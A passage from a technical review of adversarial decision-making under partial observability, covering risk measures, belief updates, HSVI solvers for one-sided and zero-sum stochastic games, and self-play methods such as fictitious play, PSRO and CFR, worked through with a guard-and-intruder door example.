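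One response is to treat the reward as uncertain too. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) treats the written reward as an imperfect proxy and trains for the worst of the rewards it might represent. The resulting policy had the best worst-case return of those compared and remained competitive on average. A variant that assumed a linear reward performed worse when the test reward used features absent from training, so this protection also depends on choosing the right set of rewards.

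### Safety cost, violations and bad luck

The safety cost $C$, which has to stay within the limit $d$ against every attacker in the threat model, is the expected total of the harm $c$ recorded at each step:

$$C(\pi^{\text{def}}, \pi^{\text{att}}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

Because $C$ is an average, a 10% chance of a cost of 1 counts the same as a 0.1% chance of a cost of 100.

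Averaging over training episodes can conceal more. Say the limit is 30 and the defender's expected cost alternates between 20 and 40. The mean is exactly 30, although half the episodes break the limit. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, therefore add up only the excesses,

$$V_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(C_t - d,\ 0),$$

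so that safe episodes cannot cancel unsafe ones. In the example $V_T$ grows by 10 every two episodes. Each $C_t$ is still an expected cost, so a rare disaster within an episode can still disappear into it.

A stricter requirement limits the probability that anything unsafe happens at all:

$$\max_{\pi^{\text{att}}} \Pr(\text{some } s_t \text{ is unsafe}) \le \delta.$$

The probability of a violation doesn't reflect how bad the violation is, and it means little without a time span. A 1% chance of a violation per night becomes a 63% chance of at least one over 100 independent nights.

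A related measure is the probability that total reward falls short of a target. *Finite-Horizon Partially Observable Semi-Markov Games with Risk Probability Criteria* (Wen, Xia and Yu, 2025) studies it in zero-sum games with a hidden state. Such probabilities do not add up from step to step as rewards do, so the usual step-by-step equations fail. Including in the state the amount still needed to reach the target fixes this. Since rewards can depend on what the players cannot see, that amount may also be hidden. For example, a guard who doesn't know what has already gone missing would need beliefs about both past losses and the intruder. Wen and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, the game still has a value and a Nash equilibrium. They describe research on risk measures for partially observed games as at a very early stage.

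*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) accounts for both the probability and the size of bad outcomes. It is the mean loss in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, give the standard formula for a random loss $Y$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Y) = \min_{w} \left\{ w + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max(Y - w,\ 0)\right] \right\}.$$

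The best $w$ is the loss at which the worst fraction $\alpha$ begins. This threshold is called the *value at risk*, and it can stay the same even if the losses beyond it become ten times larger. The average loss over the worst fraction equals the ordinary mean when $\alpha = 1$ and approaches the worst possible loss as $\alpha$ falls towards 0.

Under the 2/3 mixture, an attack on B causes a loss of 2 with probability 1/3 and no loss otherwise. The mean loss is 2/3, but the CVaR for the worst third of outcomes is 2. Grand-Clément describes an equivalent way to calculate CVaR, in which an adversary may multiply the probability of each outcome by at most $1/\alpha$, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. With $\alpha = 1/3$, this adversary can raise the probability of losing 2 from 1/3 to 1.

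The imaginary adversary controls random outcomes but not which door the intruder chooses. A low CVaR against one intruder does not guarantee a low CVaR against another, so the defender also has to take the maximum over attackers. Because the guard's own random draw is one of the random outcomes, CVaR can penalise randomising. Always guarding B has a worst-case CVaR of 1, compared with 2 for the mixture.

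The table shows results for four policies at the doors. Except in the first column, each figure is the policy's result against the intruder who is worst for that policy on that measure.

| Policy | Loss against a coin-tossing intruder | Worst-case loss | Exploitability | Chance of a break-in | CVaR, worst third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard A | 1 | 2 | 4/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Toss a coin | 3/4 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2 |
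| Guard B with probability 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Always guard B | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

CVaR is also hard to optimise over a whole episode, so Pariente and Indelman apply it at each step to the losses still to come. This is more cautious than applying it once to the episode's total loss. For example, if each of two nights carries an independent 10% chance of losing 1, the worst tenth of two-night totals averages 1.1, but applying CVaR night by night gives 2.

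The second difficulty is hidden harm, because the cost at each step in their model is already an average over the defender's belief. If the defender believes there is a 1% chance that an intruder has done damage worth 100, and no future observation can reveal whether it has, that damage counts as a cost of 1, however small $\alpha$ is.

### Whether to prepare for the worst attacker

Liu and colleagues argue that policies built for the worst attack can be "overly cautious" and lose reward when attacks are weak or absent. Real attackers may have to get past well-protected sensors, which limits how often and how strongly they can attack. Finding the optimal attack is also difficult, particularly with limited computing power. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) adds that an attacker may have a goal other than minimizing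 the team's reward, and that a teammate may simply have broken down.

Robust training can lower a team's performance when no attacker is present, by an amount that varies greatly between tasks. Kazari and Dán compared three existing robust methods with ordinary training under this condition. In a game where five agents forage together, the robust teams scored 0.59, 0.79 and 0.71 on a normalised scale, against 0.97 for ordinary training. In a five-agent StarCraft battle, the robust teams won 94% to 98% of the time, about the same as the ordinary team's 96%.

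The argument for worst-case aims is that attackers look for weaknesses. Ganguly and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car merging into a busy lane. Other drivers may block the car if it pushes in, or speed up to close the gap if it hesitates. They are reacting to the car's policy, like the intruder who noticed that the guard ignored the alarm.

In the door example, suppose a fraction $p$ of intruders know where the guard stands and the rest toss a coin to choose a door. Always guarding B then loses $(1+p)/2$ on average and the mixture loses 2/3, so always guarding B is better as long as $p$ is below 1/3. But intruders can easily learn that the guard never leaves B, so $p$ may not stay below 1/3 for long.

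Some of the evidence against aiming for the best worst case shows only that training failed to reach it. In the foraging game, one of the robust methods scored 0.68 against the attacker from its own training but 0.03 against an attacker from another method's training, so its own attacker was far from the worst. On a simulated walking robot, Liu and colleagues compared their method, which switches among several policies between episodes, with a leading worst-case method. Their method earned 6,319 with no attack and 5,803 under the strongest attack they used, while the older method earned 4,156 and 2,722. Unless that attack was much weaker against the new method, the older one fell well short of the best achievable worst case. Its low score without an attack is therefore weak evidence of how much reward a true worst-case policy would give up.

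*Bayesian regret* is a middle course. Given attacker types $\theta$ with a prior distribution $b_0$, it compares the defender with one that knew the type in advance. In terms of loss, Kazari and Dán's definition is

$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b_0}\left[ L(\pi, \rho_\theta) - \min_{\pi'} L(\pi', \rho_\theta) \right],$$

where $\rho_\theta$ is the policy of type $\theta$. Harm that no defender could have prevented does not count against the policy. The measure also differs from policy regret, which comes up later and allows for how the attacker would have reacted to a different defender.

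The result depends heavily on whether the attacker types can react. Suppose they cannot, and 70% of intruders choose their target by coin toss while 30% always go to A. Always guarding B has the lowest regret at 0.30, compared with 0.32 for the mixture and 0.35 for always guarding A. If the share always going to A rises to 40%, always guarding A becomes best at 0.30, although its worst-case loss is 2. With fixed attackers, the term subtracted in the regret is the same for every defender policy, so minimising Bayesian regret is equivalent to minimising average loss under the prior, and at least one deterministic policy is always optimal.

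If the 40% who always go to A are replaced with intruders who respond to the guard's policy, the average loss is 0.67 for the mixture, 0.70 for always guarding B and 1.40 for always guarding A, so randomising again gives the lowest loss. BATPAL, Kazari and Dán's training method based on Bayesian regret, also uses attackers that respond to the defender. The prior is still a guess, and a type with a prior probability of one in a thousand adds only a thousandth of its regret to the total, however much damage it can do.

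## Inferring the hidden state and solving small games exactly

A prior describes what the defender expects before an episode starts. During the episode, the defender uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with observations into a belief about where the attacker is. But this requires a probability for each action the attacker might have taken, and the defender usually doesn't know those probabilities.

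### Updating a belief

Suppose the defender in a one-sided POSG has belief $b$, takes action $a^{\text{def}}$ and observes $o$. Its new belief is

$$b'(s') = \frac{1}{\Pr(o \mid b, a^{\text{def}}, \pi^{\text{att}})} \sum_{s}\sum_{a^{\text{att}}} b(s)\, \pi^{\text{att}}(a^{\text{att}} \mid s)\, T(o, s' \mid s, a^{\text{def}}, a^{\text{att}}).$$

The double sum covers every way the game could have moved to $s'$ while producing $o$. Dividing by the overall probability of $o$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In a POMDP the formula is the same without $\pi^{\text{att}}$, so everything in it comes from the model. In a game the defender has to supply an attacker policy, and different policies give different beliefs after the same observation.

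For example, give the guard at the two doors an alarm that names the right door 80% of the time. An attack on an unguarded door still costs 1 at A and 2 at B. If the intruder picks A with probability $p$, then after the alarm names A, the probability that A really is under attack is

$$\frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.2\,(1-p)}.$$

The table shows how the guard's assumption about $p$ changes its beliefs, its best response, and the worst-case loss of the resulting policy.

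| Assumed $p$ | Belief in A after alarm A | Belief in A after alarm B | Best response | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.83 | Always guard A | 2 |
| 1/2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Guard the door the alarm names | 0.4 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/9 | Either door after alarm A, B after alarm B | 1/3 to 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.03 | Always guard B | 1 |

A guard who assumes that the intruder chooses a door by tossing a coin follows the alarm, and loses 0.3 on average if the assumption is right. An intruder who always attacks door B gets past this guard whenever the alarm is wrong, which raises the average loss to 0.4. A guard who is nearly sure which door the intruder will attack ignores the alarm and does much worse.

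To find the best worst case, let $x$ be the probability of guarding B after alarm A, and $y$ the probability of guarding B after alarm B. The expected losses are

$$\text{attack on A: } 0.8x + 0.2y, \qquad \text{attack on B: } 2\left[0.2(1-x) + 0.8(1-y)\right].$$

Raising $y$ from 0 to 1 reduces the loss from attacks on B by 1.6 and increases the loss from attacks on A by only 0.2. Raising $x$ from 0 to 1 reduces the loss from attacks on B by 0.4 and increases the loss from attacks on A by 0.8, so the guard should raise $y$ to 1 before raising $x$. The losses from attacks on A and B are then $0.8x + 0.2$ and $0.4(1-x)$, which are equal at $x = 1/6$. The best strategy is therefore to always guard B after alarm B, and to guard B with probability 1/6 after alarm A. Its worst-case loss is 1/3, half the 2/3 the guard could guarantee without an alarm.

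The intruder's matching policy is to pick A with probability 1/3. Alarm A then sounds 40% of the time and leaves the guard with a belief of 2/3 in A. Guarding A risks $\tfrac13 \times 2$ and guarding B risks $\tfrac23 \times 1$, so the guard is indifferent, which is what allows it to randomise. After alarm B the belief in A is only 1/9, so guarding B costs 1/9 and guarding A costs 16/9. The average loss is

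$$0.4 \times \tfrac23 + 0.6 \times \tfrac19 = \tfrac13,$$

and no guard can do better against this intruder.

Installing the alarm also changes the intruder's behaviour. Without the alarm, the equilibrium intruder picked A with probability 2/3. The old records accurately describe that intruder, but a guard who used them to set $p = 2/3$ would conclude that it should follow the alarm, and could lose 0.4.

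A guard can avoid assuming an attacker policy by tracking only which states remain possible. This doesn't help here, because both doors remain possible whether or not the alarm goes off. The report later returns to this approach as a way to block unsafe actions.

### Solving for both policies at once

Instead of guessing the attacker's policy, we can compute it together with the defender's. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2017) does this by extending an algorithm for POMDPs. In their 2020 paper on the same class of games, Horák and colleagues give the full proofs and show how to use the result to play. Both papers use returns instead of losses, so the losses at the doors become negative and the defender tries to maximize the value.

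Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) relies on the shape of the value as a function of the defender's belief. Fix any defender policy. The attacker sees the state before it acts, so it can choose its best response separately for each starting state. If the policy guarantees a return of $\alpha(s)$ from state $s$, then from belief $b$ it guarantees

$$\sum_s b(s)\,\alpha(s).$$

A list with one number per state, called an $\alpha$-*vector*, therefore describes the guarantee completely. The optimal value $V^*(b)$ is the highest guarantee any policy achieves at $b$. Each guarantee is linear in $b$, so their maximum, $V^*$, is convex.

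At the doors, only the guard's choice is left once the alarm has sounded. Write $b$ for the probability that B is under attack. Guarding A returns $-2b$ and guarding B returns $-(1-b)$, so

$$V^*(b) = \max\{-2b,\ -(1-b)\}.$$

The graph is V-shaped. It is 0 at both ends, where the guard knows which door is under attack, and falls to its minimum of $-2/3$ at $b = 1/3$. This is the guard's belief after alarm A when the intruder plays its equilibrium strategy.

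HSVI breaks a long game into one-stage games. At belief $b$, both players choose what to do for a single step, and the current estimate $V$ gives the worth of everything that follows:

$$[HV](b) = \max_{\pi^{\text{def}}} \min_{\pi^{\text{att}}} \left\{ \mathbb{E}[R] + \gamma \sum_{a^{\text{def}},\,o} \Pr(a^{\text{def}}, o)\, V\!\left(b'\right) \right\}.$$

Here $b'$ is the belief after $a^{\text{def}}$ and $o$, updated using the same $\pi^{\text{att}}$ over which the minimum is taken. The attacker's policy is now an unknown to solve for. If a finite set of $\alpha$-vectors represents $V$, the one-stage game is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem with fast solvers.

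Replacing $V$ by $HV$ at every belief multiplies its largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, at most 0.6% of the error is left after 100 rounds. However, doing this exactly is impractical because the number of vectors grows far too quickly. Even in a POMDP with two actions and two observations, a plain implementation goes from one vector to over two billion in five rounds. HSVI instead updates one belief at a time and keeps an upper and a lower bound on the optimal value.

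The lower bound is the maximum of the $\alpha$-vectors found so far, starting with one for a defender who picks actions uniformly at random. The upper bound is built from a set of beliefs, each paired with a number that $V^*$ cannot exceed at that belief. Since $V^*$ is convex, it also lies on or below any straight line between two of these points. The first points come from a version of the game in which the defender sees everything.

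For the guard after the alarm, the lower bound starts as the expected return from choosing which target to guard by coin toss, which is $-1/2$ if A is under attack and $-1$ if B is. The upper bound starts at 0 everywhere, because a guard who saw the intruder would never lose. Solving the one-stage game at $b = 1/3$ lowers the upper bound there from 0 to $-2/3$. This also lowers the bound at every belief between $1/3$ and the endpoints 0 and 1. At $b = 2/3$ it falls to $-1/3$, which happens to be the true value.

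### Choosing beliefs and knowing when to stop

HSVI improves the bounds through a series of trials. Each trial simulates a game from the initial belief $b_0$:

1. At the current belief, solve the one-stage game twice, once with the lower bound as $V$ and once with the upper bound, and use the results to tighten both bounds.
2. Take the attacker's policy from the lower-bound game and the defender's from the upper-bound game. Each side is then optimistic about its own prospects.
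3. For each defender action and observation, compute the next belief $b'$ and the amount by which the gap between the bounds at $b'$ exceeds a tolerance $\rho$. Multiply this excess by the probability of reaching $b'$.
4. Move to the belief with the largest product. If no product is positive, end the trial and update the bounds again at each visited belief on the way back.

The effort therefore goes to beliefs that are both likely and poorly understood. The tolerance at depth $t$ follows

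$$\rho(0) = \varepsilon, \qquad \rho(t+1) = \frac{\rho(t) - 2\delta D}{\gamma},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the precision wanted at the start, $\delta$ is half the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns, and $D$ is a small positive number. Dividing by $\gamma$ loosens the tolerance with depth, since later rewards count for less. If returns range from 0 to 100, with $\varepsilon = 1$, $\gamma = 0.95$ and a negligible $D$, the tolerance passes 100 after about 90 steps, so no trial looks further ahead than that.

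The POMDP version has no $2\delta D$ term. The game version needs this margin because the attacker can change its policy slightly and bring the defender to a belief very close, but not identical, to one the algorithm has already handled, and this could otherwise repeat forever. With the margin, handling one belief also handles every belief within distance $D$. Only finitely many beliefs can be more than $D$ apart from each other, so the algorithm eventually runs out of new ones.

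HSVI stops when the gap between the bounds at $b_0$ is at most $\varepsilon$. Horák and colleagues prove that it terminates for any $\varepsilon > 0$ if the game has finitely many states, actions and observations and $\gamma < 1$.

### From a value to a policy

In a POMDP, an agent that knows the optimal value function can play by choosing the best action for its current belief, but in a game this can fail. After alarm A, the guard's equilibrium belief in A is 2/3 and guarding either door has the same expected return, so the guard can't work out from its belief that it should pick B with probability 1/6. If it always guards A, the intruder can make it lose 0.4. If it always guards B, every attack on A succeeds.

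The defender can solve this by keeping a second $\alpha$-vector alongside its belief. This vector records the minimum return that the rest of the defender's play must secure from each state. At every step, the defender chooses its action probabilities and a new vector for each action and observation that might follow, so that the current minimums hold in every state whatever the attacker does.

At the doors, the opening promise is to lose at most 1/3. These promises after the alarm keep it:

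| | Maximum loss if A is under attack | Maximum loss if B is under attack |
|---|---|---|
| After alarm A | 1/6 | 5/3 |
| After alarm B | 1 | 0 |

The expected loss is then at most $0.8 \times \tfrac16 + 0.2 \times 1 = \tfrac13$ from an attack on A and at most $0.2 \times \tfrac53 + 0.8 \times 0 = \tfrac13$ from an attack on B. After alarm A, guarding B with a probability above 1/6 would break the promise for door A, and a probability below 1/6 would break the promise for door B, so the promises alone determine that the probability must be exactly 1/6.

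The defender uses its belief to choose among the policies that keep the promises. That belief depends on an assumed attacker policy and may be wrong, but an error in the belief can't push the return below the promised level. Horák and colleagues prove that a defender playing this way gets at least the lower bound at $b_0$ against every attacker policy in the game. Once the gap is at most $\varepsilon$, the defender's exploitability is also at most $\varepsilon$.

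The guarantee also holds if the algorithm stops early, but with a weaker lower bound. It depends on the model being accurate. If the real alarm is right only 70% of the time, a guard that plays the 1/6 policy will lose 0.5 to an intruder who always attacks B.

### Pursuit, search and patrolling

In 2017, Horák and colleagues tested HSVI on three kinds of security game played on graphs. They scaled the returns so that the value of each game lay in a range of 100 points, set $\gamma$ to 0.95, and ran the algorithm until the gap was at most 1.

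In the pursuit games, two pursuers start in one corner of a grid three squares high and try to catch an evader who starts in the opposite corner. The games ranged from 143 states and 2,671 transitions to 1,299 states and 34,807 transitions. Solving time grew exponentially with the grid's width, from an average of 9 seconds at three squares to 3.5 hours at six. An earlier algorithm designed specifically for pursuit games scaled about equally well.

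In the search games, an attacker tries to cross a graph through two checkpoint zones that the defender's units patrol. The attacker leaves a trace at each place it enters and can use an extra move to remove it. The number of states is a poor guide to how long a game takes to solve. HSVI solved the largest game, with 4,656 states and 121,239 transitions, within 27 minutes, but took up to 3.5 hours on a game with only 964 states and 9,633 transitions. The largest game had two units in the first zone and one in the second, while the smaller game had a single unit in each zone, which made the units harder to coordinate.

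The patrolling games resemble the guard's original problem without the alarm, on random graphs of 7 to 15 places. When an attack took three turns, HSVI solved every game in under 12 minutes and was generally faster than a specialised algorithm for the same problem. When an attack took four turns, some games were still unsolved after 10 hours. HSVI did worst on graphs with 13 places, where it reached the target gap in 60% of games. The average gap in the unsolved games was small, so their lower bounds were still useful guarantees. These games had at most 856 states.

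Real networks are much larger, and a belief needs a probability for every state. Horák and colleagues addressed this for the honeypot game in 2019 with a compact representation of the value function. They noted in 2020 that the compact version handles larger games than the original but loses the original's theoretical guarantees.

HSVI as described also needs a finite list of states, so it can't handle a vehicle that moves through continuous space and senses the road with a camera. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023) extends one-sided games to this case. The state can be continuous, and the defender observes it only through a neural network with a finite number of possible outputs. The attacker is again fully informed, and the solver is a version of HSVI.

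### What no algorithm can decide

HSVI guarantees an answer to within $\varepsilon$, but an exact answer is impossible in general. In 1999, Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that no algorithm can decide, for every infinite-horizon POMDP, discounted or not, whether some policy has an expected return above a given threshold. Horák and colleagues point out that this result also applies to POSGs, since a POMDP is a POSG with one player.

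Discounting does make approximation possible. If no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in absolute value, everything from step $T$ onwards is worth at most

$$\frac{\gamma^T R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Cutting the game off late enough therefore leaves a finite game with as small an error as one likes. The borderline case remains undecidable, because when the true value equals the threshold exactly, the bounds can close in on it from both sides forever without settling the question. For most purposes, it is enough for a defender to know its worst-case loss to within 0.001. Without discounting, even the approximate question is undecidable.

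With a fixed number of steps, all these questions are decidable, and the difficulty is time. The standard results concern deciding whether some policy reaches a given return within a number of steps no larger than the number of states:

- For a POMDP the problem is PSPACE-complete, as Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987. Almost all computer scientists believe that such problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it.
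- For a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents the problem is NEXP-complete, as Bernstein and colleagues showed in the early 2000s. Problems in this class provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

A linear program can solve a zero-sum game between one defender and one attacker in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, but the tree grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### When both sides have something hidden

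If the intruder is also uncertain, each player must again form beliefs about the other's beliefs, and a probability distribution over states no longer summarises the game for both players.

Researchers get around this with an *occupancy state*, a probability distribution over the hidden state and both players' full histories. Neither player can observe it, but an imaginary central planner who knows both policies can calculate it. At each step, the planner chooses a decision rule for each player that specifies what to do after every history that player might have. As with policies in a Dec-POMDP, the number of possible rules grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps.

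Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022) used this idea in *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* to build the first HSVI-type solver for general zero-sum POSGs. They proved that it finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal solution in finite time, but that time can be very long. In a later comparison on standard test problems, it took 500 seconds on the three-step version of the game Adversarial Tiger and ran out of time on the four-step version.

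That comparison comes from Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs*. They also identify a flaw in the occupancy-state approach. The planner picks decision rules as though it could see the occupancy state, which the real players cannot see, so turning its solution into policies takes extra bookkeeping. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (2025) fixed this by also keeping a separate set of occupancy states for each player. The resulting planner's game has the same value as the original game, and its equilibria correspond to those of the original.

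Each update in the 2025 method requires one large linear program that handles both players' choices jointly. Escudie and colleagues split it into two smaller ones, in which the planner first chooses player 1's decision rule and then player 2's. This order applies only to the calculation. In the game, the players still move at the same time, and player 2 learns nothing about player 1's move. The table compares the two methods, with times in seconds.

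| Game | Steps | 2025 method: time | 2025 method: exploitability | Two-part update: time | Two-part update: exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Tiger | 10 | 7,648 | 0.05 | 287 | 0.02 |
| MABC | 7 | 3,298 | 0.04 | 178 | 0.00 |
| Recycling | 10 | 23,798 | 0.05 | 1,616 | 0.00 |
| Recycling | 3 | 5 | 0.00 | 27 | 0.00 |
| Competitive Tiger | 7 | 1,685 | 0.06 | 450 | 0.08 |

The two-part update is much faster on most of the longer games. On a 14-step Adversarial Tiger, it reached an exploitability of 0.18 after 1,840 seconds, while the 2025 method had already run out of time at 12 steps. However, it is slower on the shortest Recycling game, and its strategies are slightly more exploitable on Competitive Tiger. The time for one update is polynomial in the number of histories and stored vectors, but the number of histories still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

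In October 2026, the same group reached 100 steps with a different approach. The algorithm in *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026) keeps one policy for each player and calculates what that policy guarantees against a best response, rather than approximating the value of the game across all occupancy states. It then looks for better decision rules only in the situations that the two current policies lead to, and gradually mixes each improvement into the existing policy. Some random exploration keeps every history possible, so no part of the game drops out of the calculation.

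On the 100-step version of MABC, which has a value of about 1.06, this took 1,920 seconds and reached an exploitability of 0.03. On the 100-step Recycling game, which has a value of about 4.9, it took 4,180 seconds, but exploitability was still 0.68. CFR+, a method from poker research that repeatedly adjusts both players' policies to reduce their regret, took 10,042 and 13,087 seconds on the same two games and ended with exploitabilities of 0.2 and 2. The 2025 method and the 2022 solver both ran out of time.

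This algorithm has a longer reach but a weaker guarantee. Escudie and colleagues prove that the policies converge to the set of equilibria if the algorithm solves each local problem exactly, covers enough of the game and shrinks its steps at a suitable rate. The theorem doesn't bound the policies' distance from that set after a given time, so a user has to rely on measured exploitability, which these experiments only approximate.

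It is also unclear which of the two 2026 methods is better on games that both can handle. On the 10-step Adversarial Tiger, conservative policy iteration reached an exploitability of 0.24 in 824 seconds, far worse than the two-part update's 0.02 in 287 seconds. But the two papers report different results for the 2025 method on that game, 0.05 in 7,648 seconds in one and 0.18 in 956 seconds in the other, so their figures may not be comparable.

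## Training by self-play when the game is too large to solve

The largest search game that HSVI solved had 4,656 states, whereas three-by-three Hex has about 19 billion when neither player can see the other's moves. For games this large, researchers usually turn to *self-play*, in which a defender and an attacker learn by playing each other, or one neural network learns both roles. Nobody has to guess the attacker's policy in advance, because the attacker learns one too. But training may never converge when both sides learn at once.

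### How learners chase each other

If one player of rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, its opponent learns to play paper. The first player then learns scissors, the opponent learns rock, and so on. Each new policy is a best response to the one before it but loses every game to the next. Whenever training stops, an opponent that knows the final policy can always beat it.

Smaller steps don't fix this. Take the two doors without an alarm, where the guard watches door B with probability $q$ and the intruder attacks door A with probability $p$. The guard's expected loss is $pq + 2(1-p)(1-q)$. If both sides repeatedly take a small step in the direction that helps them, with step size $\eta$, then

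$$q \leftarrow q - \eta(3p-2), \qquad p \leftarrow p + \eta(3q-2).$$

Neither policy changes at the equilibrium, where $p$ and $q$ are both 2/3. Anywhere else, if the intruder favours A, the guard shifts towards A, the intruder then shifts towards B, and the guard follows. With $\eta = 0.1$, the two policies circle the equilibrium about once every 22 steps. Each lap is about two and a half times as wide as the last, until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1.

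*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves that a broad family of learning rules has this problem even with infinitely small steps. If a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every action, the policies keep returning close to earlier policies and never converge. However, *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) notes that the average of the policies over time does converge to an equilibrium for learners of this kind.

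### Fictitious play

The oldest remedy, which George Brown introduced in 1951, is to respond to everything the opponent has done so far instead of only its latest policy. Let $A$ be the table of payoffs to the first player, and let $x_t$ and $y_t$ count how often each player has used each action by round $t$. In *fictitious play* the players then choose

$$i_t \in \arg\max_i\, (A y_t)_i, \qquad j_t \in \arg\min_j\, (A^{\top} x_t)_j.$$

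Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the players' average policies converge to equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game. The actions they play each round keep cycling. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) analyses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the players repeat one action, then switch to the next, and each run is one play longer than the run before. After $t$ rounds the latest run is about $\sqrt{2t}$ plays long, or a fraction $\sqrt{2/t}$ of the history. That fraction is 2% after 5,000 rounds and 0.2% after 500,000, so the average settles down even though the players keep switching actions.

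When the distance from equilibrium shrinks as $t^{-1/2}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds, getting ten times closer takes a hundred times as many rounds. Some games converge more slowly. For every whole number $k \ge 2$, Abernethy and colleagues construct a game with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ actions per player in which the distance shrinks only as $t^{-1/k}$. With $k = 4$, each player has 20 actions, and getting ten times closer takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

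In a game with many steps, playing the average means picking one past policy at random at the start and following it to the end. *Neural fictitious self-play* (NFSP) avoids storing every past policy by training two networks. One learns a best response by reinforcement learning, and the other learns to imitate the agent's past behaviour. The second network approximates the average, so it is the one to deploy.

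### Double oracle and PSRO

Fictitious play gives every past response equal weight, even the useless ones. The *double oracle* algorithm works out which of them matter. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a deep learning method called *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO):

1. Give each player a single policy, such as acting at random.
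2. Play every policy of one side against every policy of the other and record the average results in a table.
3. Treat the table as a one-shot game and solve it, which gives each side a mixture over its own policies.
4. For each side, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against the other side's mixture. Add it to the set and return to step 2.

Suppose both players of rock-paper-scissors start with only rock. The best response is paper, and when the game contains only rock and paper, the solution is to play paper. The best response to that is scissors, and once all three actions are included, the solution is to play each a third of the time. No new policy can beat this mixture, so the algorithm has found the equilibrium, but only after adding every action in the game. In the worst case, the algorithm must also add every policy in a large game, and each addition requires solving a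 reinforcement learning problem.

Lanctot and colleagues show that several other methods differ from PSRO only in step 3. Weighting all of the opponent's policies equally gives fictitious play, while putting all the weight on the newest one brings back the cycle from rock to paper to scissors.

A PSRO mixture is safe against the policies in its table, but it is safe against other policies only if step 4 finds the best responses that exist. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a test in the fighting game Street Fighter in which a newly trained opponent learned to beat a fixed PSRO agent. The opponent won 97% of the time when the agent played on one side of the screen and 88% when the agent played on the other.

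### Counterfactual regret minimisation

*Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR) does not require computing best responses. The *regret* for an action is how much more reward a player would have received by always choosing that action instead of playing as they did. In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players' average regret goes to zero, their average policies converge to a Nash equilibrium. CFR minimises regret separately at each *information state* (another name for one player's own history).

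To compare actions at an information state $s$, CFR uses a counterfactual value. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, define it for player $i$ as

$$v_i(s) = \frac{\sum_{h \in s} P_{-i}(h)\, u_i(h)}{\sum_{h \in s} P_{-i}(h)},$$

where $h$ runs over the full histories of the game that player $i$ cannot tell apart at $s$, and $u_i(h)$ is the expected return from there. $P_{-i}(h)$ is the probability that chance and the opponent play their part in reaching $h$. The formula leaves out player $i$'s own probability, so the player can evaluate situations that its current policy avoids.

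For example, suppose the guard again has the alarm that names the right door 80% of the time, and both the guard and the intruder start by choosing doors with a coin toss. After alarm A, guarding A loses $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$ on average and guarding B loses 0.8, so the guard's coin toss loses 0.6. The regret for not guarding A is therefore 0.2. CFR adds up these regrets over rounds, weighting each by how likely chance and the opponent are to lead to $s$, and picks actions in proportion to their positive totals. So the guard follows alarm A every time in the next round, the intruder shifts towards B, and the guard's averages move towards the 1/6 policy.

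CFR usually needs far fewer rounds than fictitious play when a computer can go through the whole game in every round. Rudolph and colleagues ran both for 512 rounds on four board games with hidden moves. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries to move to an occupied square loses the turn. The CFR column is for a variant that gives less weight to early rounds.

| Game | Information states | Exploitability, fictitious play | Exploitability, discounted CFR |
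|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.193 | 0.0010 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 0.102 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 0.287 | 0.0004 |

Dark Hex is easy for both because the first player's winning strategy needs no randomness.

In larger games, the learner sees only sampled playthroughs. The direct adaptation of CFR corrects each result for how likely that playthrough was, which makes the feedback very noisy in long games. A later method, ESCHER, removes this correction but has to explore by choosing actions uniformly at random, so it may rarely visit the situations that matter.

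### Regularised policy gradients

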